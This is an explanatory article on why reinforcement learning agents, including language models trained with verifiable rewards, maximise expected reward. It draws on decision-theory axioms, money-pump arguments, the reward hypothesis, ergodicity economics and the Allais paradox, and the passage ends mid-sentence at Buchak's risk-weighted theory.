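# Expected reward as the objective of a learning agent

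## What does it mean for an agent to maximise expected reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, systems learn to act by trial and error. After each choice, the system receives a number called the reward, and over time it shifts towards the choices that bring more reward. Researchers have used this method to train robots and programs that play Go and video games, and they now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rewards are usually uncertain, since the same choice can bring a large reward on one occasion and none on the next. The standard objective is therefore to maximise expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

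The agent is whatever does the choosing, and the environment is everything it deals with. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, a proposal for defining intelligence in machines, write the exchange as one long string of observations o, rewards r and actions a:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

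The reward comes from the environment, so the environment is where the task lives. Someone who wants a chess program sets up an environment that pays for wins; someone who wants a maze-solver sets up one that pays for getting out. The agent's own aim is the same in both, namely to collect reward. (That every goal can take this form is a further claim, the reward hypothesis.)

The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, which gives each available action a probability in each situation:

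π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in situation s

A policy can put all its probability on one action or spread it over several.

### A game with two coins

Legg and Hutter explain the set-up with the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins, worth a dollar in total, if the guess is correct and loses nothing if it is wrong.

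Two fair coins can fall in four equally likely ways, and two of the four show exactly one head. Guessing "one" therefore wins with probability 1/2, while "none" and "two" each win with probability 1/4. To get the expectation of a reward, multiply each possible amount by its probability and add up:

E[r] = Σ (amount × probability)

The expected reward for guessing "one" is $1 × 1/2 + $0 × 1/2, or 50 cents. For either of the other guesses, it is 25 cents. Over 100 rounds, the expected winnings are $50 for guessing "one" every time and $25 for making either of the other guesses every time.

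No single round pays 50 cents, and the better guess does not always win more. If one player always guesses "none" and another always guesses "one" on the same coins, the first does better whenever both coins come up tails, which happens a quarter of the time. Over 100 rounds, the first player still finishes ahead about one time in a thousand.

A policy can also mix guesses, for example by choosing "one" with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25, or 40 cents a round. The expected reward of any mixture is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its guesses, so it cannot beat the best of them. The best player here guesses "one" every time, despite knowing that it will be wrong half the time, so the probabilities in a policy are not a record of what the agent believes about the coins. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a decision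 model for language tasks, similarly notes that a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so it trains the model's answer but not its stated confidence.

### Rewards that come later

A guess in the coin game has no effect on the rounds after it. A move in chess does, and so the agent has to consider the total reward of a whole run, its return, with later rewards usually counting for less:

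G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. In Legg and Hutter's example, with γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 now if it is ten steps away, and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum of rewards may otherwise not be finite.

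The choice of discount factor, γ, can change which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with another that spends 80 steps exploring, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 on every later step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer draws level only at step 640. With γ at 0.95, the quick agent wins by a wide margin because the explorer's higher rewards come so late that they are discounted to almost nothing. The explorer comes out ahead only if γ is above roughly 0.998. The mathematics does not determine γ, so somebody has to choose it before the agents can be ranked.

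Averaging the return gives the quantity that the agent is meant to maximise, the expected return:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × G(τ)

Expected return is the sum, over every way τ that a run might go, of the run's return multiplied by its probability under the policy. When each run is a single step, as in one round of the coin game, expected return and expected reward are the same number. The probability of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy takes the action in that step and the probability that the environment responds as it does. The agent controls only the policy's probabilities. It cannot change the return of any given run, so it can raise expected return only by making high-return runs more likely.

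One more definition turns this into a comparison between actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from simply following the policy. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. For the mixed policy above, which earns 40 cents a round, guessing "one" has an advantage of +10 cents and each of the other guesses has an advantage of −15 cents. (Later rounds cancel out because the guess does not affect them.) These advantages sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy makes each guess, as they do for any policy. The policy improves when probability moves from actions with negative advantages to actions with positive ones.

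### What the agent gets, what it can expect, and what it estimates

Now suppose that the coins are bent and each lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Two heads then come up with probability 0.64, one head with 0.32 and none with 0.04. Over 100 rounds, always guessing "two" wins an expected $64, while always guessing "one", the best choice with fair coins, wins $32. "One" remains the best guess as long as the chance of heads is between one third and two thirds. But a player who does not know how far the coins are bent cannot work out the best guess in advance. It has to learn from play, for instance by counting heads, as Legg and Hutter suggest.

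This is where people tend to run three different numbers together. Imagine that the player has guessed "two" four times with these coins, won once, and has just lost. The reward it received in the last round is 0. The expected reward of the guess is 64 cents, and it was 64 cents before anyone sat down to play, because it is a fact about the coins. The player's estimate of that expected reward, if it simply averages its winnings from the guess, is 25 cents:

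estimate for a = total reward received from a ÷ number of times the agent took a

About one in seven sets of four tries will be this unlucky or worse. With enough tries the estimate converges to the true value, but an agent has to act before then.

The objective is expected reward, which the agent never observes. It can only estimate it from the rewards it receives, and those estimates can mislead it. In the game as Legg and Hutter describe it, the damage is limited because the coins are visible after every round, so a player who has stopped guessing "two" still sees when both coins land heads. If the coins were covered and only the payout shown, the player's average for "two" would stay at 25 cents until the player tried that guess again. Most learning problems are like the covered game. The agent finds out only what its own action earned, so it must sometimes choose options that currently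 look worse to learn about them.

### Rewards of 1 and 0

The dollar in the coin game does very little work. Pay 1 for success and 0 for failure, write p for the probability of success, and the expected reward is

E[r] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, maximising expected reward is the same as maximising p, the probability of success. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that on a single task p also determines the entire distribution of the reward, so the average omits nothing. With graded rewards, the average can omit information, since two policies may have the same mean but very different chances of an exceptional result.

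Developers of language models use this kind of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a frequent choice for fine-tuning, the question is the situation and the model's whole answer is the action. A program checks the final result. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard form of the reward, which is 1 if the extracted answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and takes the expected reward over the training questions. That expectation is the model's probability of answering correctly, which Tajwar and colleagues (2026) call the pass rate in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over questions. It is the model's average accuracy with one attempt per question.

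*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a well-known early demonstration. The company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems without first showing it worked examples by humans, sampling 16 answers to each question. During training, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Besides accuracy, the objective included a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between the right tags. It also included a small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the model near a reference version of itself.

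The three numbers from the coin game appear here too: the 1 or 0 each answer receives, the model's true probability of getting the question right, and the success rate among the sampled answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that only the success rate is available during training, not the true probability. The gap between the two can be large. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a batch of 16 independent answers has about a 44 per cent chance of containing no correct answer, which would make the estimated accuracy zero.

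"Trained on its average accuracy" also needs a qualification about the algorithm. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what several popular methods maximise when rewards are 1 or 0. REINFORCE, the plainest of the methods that follow the policy gradient (the direction of change that raises expected return fastest), does maximise average accuracy. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the answers that turned out correct, comes close to maximising the average logarithm of p. GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and comes close to maximising the arcsine of the square root of p. All of these go up when p goes up. They differ in how much a small gain on one question counts against the same gain on another, which the slopes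 of the idealised functions make visible:

| Method | Weight of a small gain at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Plain expected reward values a gain of one percentage point equally wherever it occurs. Rejection sampling gives the most weight to questions the model nearly always fails.

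Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain accuracy. They observe that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all of them, by always answering correctly. Tajwar and colleagues think that the logarithm is the principled choice, since ordinary supervised training maximises it, and that expected reward is only a first approximation to it. Their version beat GRPO on every model and task they tried. That result does not settle the question of principle, but it suggests that the choice matters in practice despite the shared optimum. A real model never gets everything right, so the weight an objective gives each question influences which questions the model gets better at.

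All of this assumes that the average is the right quantity to maximise. Why should 50 cents guide the guess of a player who has only one round and will win either a dollar or nothing? Legg and Hutter also restrict every reward to the range from 0 to 1, and it is not obvious what this limit changes or what could go wrong without it. If the environment paid a dollar for every guess, right or wrong, all three guesses would have an advantage of zero. What would an agent learn from that game?

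## Why should uncertain rewards be averaged?

In one round of the coin game, the player wins either a dollar or nothing, never the expected 50 cents. Using that expected value to choose a guess therefore needs to be justified. There are several justifications, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### The long run

Suppose first that the player has many rounds ahead. With fair coins, a player who guesses "one" for 100 rounds has about a 73 per cent chance of averaging within 5 cents of the expected 50 cents. Over 1,000 rounds the chance is about 99.9 per cent. This is the law of large numbers. If someone repeats a gamble with expected value μ, and the n repeats are independent, then for any margin ε, however small,

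P(the average of the n results is within ε of μ) → 1 as n grows

Someone who will face the same choice between gambles many times, and who cares about the total reward, does well to choose the gamble with the highest expected value. A developer who plans to ask a language model a million unrelated questions is close to that position.

The law of large numbers supports averaging when a gamble is repeated many times, but most decisions are not like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with different odds each time. The repeats must also be independent, and repeated medical treatments often are not. If one course of antibiotics fails, resistant bacteria may have spread, which makes the next course more likely to fail too. The law also only establishes what is very probable,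 so a run of bad luck of any length remains possible.

Even if the better gamble will very probably come out ahead, we need a rule for acting on probabilities before we can conclude that one should choose it. One obvious rule is to pick whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), showed that this rule can produce a cycle of preferences. To put numbers on his example, let X pay $1 with probability 0.51 and lose $100 otherwise. Let Y pay nothing. Let Z lose $1 with probability 0.51 and pay $100 otherwise. X probably beats Y, Y probably beats Z, and Z beats X about three times in four.

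Samuelson was mainly arguing against a lunch colleague, to whom he had offered a bet on one coin toss that would win the colleague $200 or lose him $100. The colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. The 100 bets are attractive because their expected gain is $5,000, and the colleague would lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 of them, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

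Samuelson answered with a theorem. Suppose the colleague ranks gambles by the average value he places on his resulting wealth, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Then he would prefer to skip the last toss, whatever had happened before it, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the series of 100.

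The law of large numbers makes the average gain per toss more predictable, but the total gain becomes less predictable. The standard deviation of the total is $150 for one toss and $1,500 for a hundred. Samuelson thought his colleague really wanted to split the risk, by making 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, those bets have the same expected gain as the single large bet, $50, but a standard deviation of only $15.

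The theorem depends on the colleague refusing the single bet at every level of wealth. If he counts each dollar below his present wealth as two and a half times a dollar above it, one toss scores ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, and he refuses. Two tosses score ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, and he accepts. He makes no mistake, because after the first toss the second is worth taking whether he won or lost. Samuelson allowed for such cases in a footnote, but readers seem to have missed it. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, describes a literature divided between people who extended Samuelson's result and people who thought it wrong-headed to refuse a long series of good bets. Ross considers Samuelson's analysis correct but deliberately limited, and thinks it left a general but mistaken impression that accepting the series is a fallacy.

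Repetition can therefore make a gamble acceptable, but whether it does depends on how the person values the possible totals.

### Four axioms about preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave an argument in the 1940s that covers a single choice. It starts from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities. Write A ≿ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B if it is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

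- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1 (exclusive).
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the independence axiom with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Tails yields chocolate either way, so the preference should hold for any nonzero chance of heads.

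Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number called its utility, such that

A ≿ B exactly when Σ P(o | A) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | B) × u(o)

Averaging follows from the axioms, although none of them refers to it. Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. By continuity, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as a banana. Suppose that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of an apple. If an apple has utility 1 and chocolate has utility 0, a banana then has utility 0.6. Now suppose the agent is offered a fair coin toss between a banana and chocolate. By independence, replacing the banana with the 60 per cent gamble leaves the toss exactly as good as it was. The agent then gets an apple with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and chocolate otherwise, so the toss has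 utility 0.3, which is the average of 0.6 and 0.

Every lottery boils down in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and that chance is the average utility of the lottery. Independence also makes a higher chance of the best outcome preferable to a lower one, so the agent ranks lotteries by their averages. Without independence, a banana might be worth more or less inside a gamble than on a plate, and the swap would fail. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likens the axiom to a cancellation law, and traces to it the fact that one number per outcome is enough. (Many people break it in a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.)

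The player with one round left can win either a dollar or nothing. For anyone who accepts independence and would like the dollar, a bigger chance of it is better, and this requires no further assumption about risk. The same is true of a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, provided that correctness is all that matters about the answer.

With three or more outcomes, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain. Suppose staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10, carrying it 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with 4.4 against 4. The only changes that never affect which choice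 is better are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same number to each.

So the theorem shows that there is some utility to average, but it doesn't justify averaging money. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, a lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper may not, although its average payout is 10,000 ducats for both.

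The theorem also does not justify averaging whatever reward a programmer has written down. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the numbers from preferences, whereas the designer of a learning agent usually writes the numbers first, and they then determine the agent's attitude to risk. If a robot gets 1 for a small delivery, 10 for a large one and 0 for none, maximising expected reward makes it prefer an 11 per cent chance of the large delivery to a certain small one. The designer may never have considered that trade, and may dislike it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the general point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

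### Paying for inconsistent preferences

One defence of the axioms is that people who break them will, in some situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an example involving a new professor and a corrupt dean. The professor prefers contract A (a full professorship at $5,000) to B (an associate professorship at $5,500), B to C (an assistant professorship at $6,000), and C to A. Holding A, the professor pays the dean $20 to switch to C, another $20 to switch to B and another $20 to switch back to A, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

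A professor who sees this coming can take C and stop there. But Gustafsson has another version that works against people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A, with no further offers, for a small fee. If the professor refuses to pay, the dean will offer B instead of A, and if the professor refuses that too, C instead of A. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, at which they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. So the first choice is between B and paying to keep A. Since the professor prefers A to B by more than the fee, the professor pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

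An agent that violates independence can lose money in a similar way. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin toss between a banana and chocolate to one between an apple and chocolate. It holds the banana toss, and a trader offers to leave it alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses to pay and the coin lands on banana, the trader will offer to swap the banana for an apple. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay would effectively give it the apple toss, which it likes less. It therefore pays the fee, even though it could have kept the banana toss for free by refusing both offers.

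Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second, violates continuity. A trader can charge such a person a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small reduction in the risk, but it is not so clear that paying is foolish when the risk is of death.

The usual reply to all these arguments is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. A professor who resolves to refuse every offer loses nothing. Gustafsson answers that the professor still prefers C to A at the last offer, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If the resolution removes that preference, the professor's preferences are no longer cyclic, which is what the argument was meant to achieve.

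This answer seems right about cycles but is less persuasive about completeness, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Some agents may have no preference between A and B without being indifferent, so that they still have none when A is made slightly worse. Such an agent might swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, observes that the agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Following this rule does not require it to act against a preference, because it has none between B and the worse A.

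This rule makes choices depend on the past, whereas Gustafsson assumes throughout that only what can still happen should affect a choice. But an agent with no preference between two options still has to choose, and it is hard to see why using its past choices to do so would be irrational. This matters because Gustafsson uses completeness in arguing for transitivity, continuity and the full-strength version of independence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which cites a formal version of such a rule by Petersen, concludes that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. The money pumps make a strong case against some inconsistencies, particularly cyclic preferences, but they do not show that every sensible agent has a single utility function.

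### Can rewards express every goal?

The four axioms apply to whole outcomes, but a learning agent receives its rewards one step at a time. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (a scalar is a single number).

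Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the preferred lottery.

If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and a reward is easy to construct. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility. The trouble is that this payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. What designers normally want is a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with that step placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

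u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t in front of two lotteries must multiply the difference in u between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends on the step and not on the lotteries. (The original version uses only preferences, without u.) If γ(t) is 1, and the agent will get one of two histories with probability ½ each, it must be indifferent to which history step t comes before, even if it likes one far more than the other.

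The main theorem is now a short step away. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t on its own. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this formula repeatedly gives the discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. Legg and Hutter's comparison of two agents left the value of γ open, but on this account γ is part of the goal. The preferences also determine the reward, except for its scale. Adding the same bonus to every step, for example, could change the preferences by making the agent favour longer runs.

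Suppose an agent moves left or right twice, and its goal is to make two different moves. A reward that depends only on the second move cannot express this goal, because it would have to favour right after left and left after right. Abel and Ho restate a more general result from 2021, that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward picks out. In the two-move case, an ordinary reward works if the agent's observation at the second move includes the first move.

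Constraints are harder to deal with. Imagine a taxi that should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. A dangerous trip earns 1 and scores −1, and a safe trip earns 0 and scores +1. Certain danger breaks the constraint, so an even chance of either trip is better. Now mix each of these options half and half with a safe trip:

| Option | Expected earnings | Expected safety | Allowed? |
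|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous trip | 1 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of either | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Dangerous trip, mixed with safe | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance, mixed with safe | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

The even chance was better before the mixing, but afterwards the option built from the dangerous trip is better, because both options satisfy the constraint and it earns more. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with similar payoffs. Adding memory doesn't help, because without independence there is no utility to average, even over complete histories. A goal that gives one consideration absolute priority over another, such as safety over any amount of earnings, violates continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* studies such goals, which need a ranked list of numbers rather than the single number that ordinary goals need.

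One response is to reject the goal. Bowling and colleagues point out that under a constraint like the taxi's, the right way to continue after a given history can depend on what would have happened in histories that never occurred, which they find harder to defend than a plain violation of independence. A taxi company might answer that it does care about its accident rate across all trips. Bowling and colleagues settled the hypothesis by finding the exact conditions under which it holds. Under their interpretation of what a goal is, rewards can express every goal that satisfies the five axioms, but whether a particular goal should satisfy them is still open to argument.

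### Working backwards

Researchers also have a practical reason for using expected return. Abel and Ho remark that much of the history of rewards has more to do with ease of computation than with which goals rewards can express. A two-step decision shows why the average is so convenient.

A robot in a hallway can go left or right, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left gives no reward and leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. Going right gives a reward of 2 and leads to room Z. In each room the robot makes one more choice, and then the run ends.

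| Room | Better action pays | Other action pays |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 0 |

Start at the end. A robot that chooses well gets 10 in room X, 2 in Y and 3 in Z, so these are the values of the rooms. Then go back one step:

left: 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 5.4

right: 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7

The robot should go left, and the value of being in the hallway is 5.4. The general rule is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

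V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′) ]

Here V*(s) is the expected return from situation s under the best policy, and s′ is the next situation. V*(s) equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of s′, for the action that makes this sum largest.

The equation relies on one number to represent everything that might happen in a room, which is valid because expectation is linear. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and averaging within each room and then across rooms gives the same result as averaging over whole runs. Any reward the robot earned before entering a room adds the same amount to both of its options there, so the robot can ignore it when choosing between them.

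Under other objectives, the best choice can depend on rewards already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses either 0 or 1 as its second reward. Suppose it wants a high average return but pays a penalty for variance. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A single value for the second step, regardless of the first reward, no longer works.

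The work saved by the Bellman equation grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible responses at every step, there are about a million different runs of ten steps. If the agent can only be in 20 different situations, working backwards requires computing at most 200 values. The same approach can handle some other goals if it keeps track of more information. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) works backwards with whole distributions of returns instead of their averages, and can add a running record of the reward so far to the situation. Abel and Ho mention keeping the return within a set range as a goal that this makes possible.

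Averages are also easy to estimate without knowing any of the probabilities, by running the policy n times and taking the mean of the returns. With returns between 0 and 1, the standard error from 10,000 independent runs is at most 0.005, however many different ways a run might go. The law of large numbers applies better here than it did to careers and marriages, because a simulator can repeat the same gamble ten thousand times. Even a single run gives an estimate that is right on average. For example, scoring one answer as 1 or 0 gives such an estimate of p, the model's probability of success. Tajwar and colleagues favour the logarithm of p as the objective, but no fixed number of attempts gives an estimate of it that is right on average for every p.

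These reasons show that averaging is convenient, but not that the average is the right thing to want. The robot calculates 5.4 for going left even if its owner would find an even chance of ending up in room Y unacceptable. The convenience also doesn't extend to expected utility in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make choices that fully comply with the axioms in a feasible amount of time, so it has to approximate. The hallway is easy because its rewards add up step by step. A designer whose goal doesn't have that form must either make the agent keep track of more information or give it a somewhat different goal.

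## When does the average give bad advice?

A gambler starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Each head multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each tail by 0.6. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round and reaches about $13,150 after 100 rounds. Because every round raises expected wealth, an agent that maximises it never stops playing.

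Most players still lose nearly all their money. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor is √0.9, or about 0.95 a round. A player who gets 50 heads in 100 tosses finishes with 52 cents. Finishing ahead takes at least 56 heads, which happens about 14 per cent of the time, and over 1,000 rounds the chance of finishing ahead drops to about 1 in 7,000. The average stays high because a few players make enormous fortunes. More than half of the $13,150 average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, and only about one run in 62,000 has that many.

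Samuelson's colleague wanted 100 coin tosses at fixed stakes, so his gains and losses would be added together. Here each round multiplies wealth, so the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm changes by (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053 a round on average, so wealth is almost certain to fall over a long run.

### Growth as the goal

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, treat this game as the standard example of what they call ergodicity economics. They call a process ergodic if its average over time along a single run equals its expected value, and wealth in the coin game does not meet this condition. Peters and Adamou argue that the average over many imaginary gamblers is irrelevant to a real one, who has no access to the others' winnings. They propose that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their own wealth.

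This gives definite advice if the player can choose what fraction f of their wealth to stake in each round:

growth rate = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The growth rate is highest when f is a quarter, and wealth then typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. At f = ½ it typically stands still, and above that it shrinks. Expected wealth, by contrast, grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f, which is largest when the player stakes everything. (Gamblers know the growth-maximising rule as the Kelly criterion.)

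Learning algorithms can make the same mistake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) in which PPO, a widely used algorithm, learned how much to stake. Its policies lost less than staking everything, but they still finished with less than they started with. The researchers then rewarded PPO for increases in a transformed version of wealth, with the transformation estimated from data, and it learned to win. So far, researchers have tried this and similar remedies only in fairly simple environments.

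Another example from Baumann and colleagues is less of a problem for expected return than it looks. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that always goes direct will eventually be destroyed. The mistake is to average over a single trip, which leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. Expected return over the whole run takes them into account, and by that measure always taking the safe route is better for runs of 23 trips or more. In the coin game, by contrast, expected wealth favours staking everything however long the game lasts.

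### Is this still an expectation?

Maximising the growth rate in the coin game is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Bernoulli used the logarithm as a utility function in 1738, as Peters (2011) acknowledges in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. So the game gives a reason not to average money when wealth compounds, but no reason to stop averaging altogether.

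The source of the utility function is still disputed. Peters and Adamou derive it from how wealth evolves, which makes it logarithmic for gains that multiply and linear for gains that add. Expected utility theory bases it on the person's preferences. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches in a standard model of dividing money between shares and a safe asset. They agree only if the investor's risk aversion, on the usual scale, is 1. Under expected utility theory, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold half as many shares as under the growth rule.

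Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that expected utility makes no assumption about time, since it applies even to a choice that someone makes once. They also give an example where choosing the option with the highest average growth rate looks absurd. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10 to the power of −200,000. In powers of ten, the average growth rate per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so the growth rule picks A and a certain loss of practically everything. Under B, the person would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million.

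The argument for the rule depends on a long horizon, since B's disaster is almost certain to happen over 100,000 rounds but not over three. Even with a long horizon, the rule may not suit everyone. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), Samuelson granted that someone who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he would by following his own taste for risk, but saw no reason to change that taste.

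There is some evidence that circumstances affect how people gamble. In the experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and a roughly linear one when gains added. Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, suggest another explanation: multiplying gambles are harder to assess, and people are more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. The experimenters also paid out on only 10 of the 312 rounds, so participants did not take home the wealth they accumulated during the game.

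### Allais's two choices

A different utility function solves the coin game. It cannot solve a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and must choose between prizes A and B, and separately between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
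| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer A to B but D to C. No utility function allows both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of v and $5 million a utility of 1, then preferring A to B requires v > 0.89v + 0.10, or 0.11v > 0.10, while preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11v. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under the independence axiom they should not affect either choice.

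The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that these preferences can be rational. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), she argues that a rational choice depends on attitudes to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. Her theory ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

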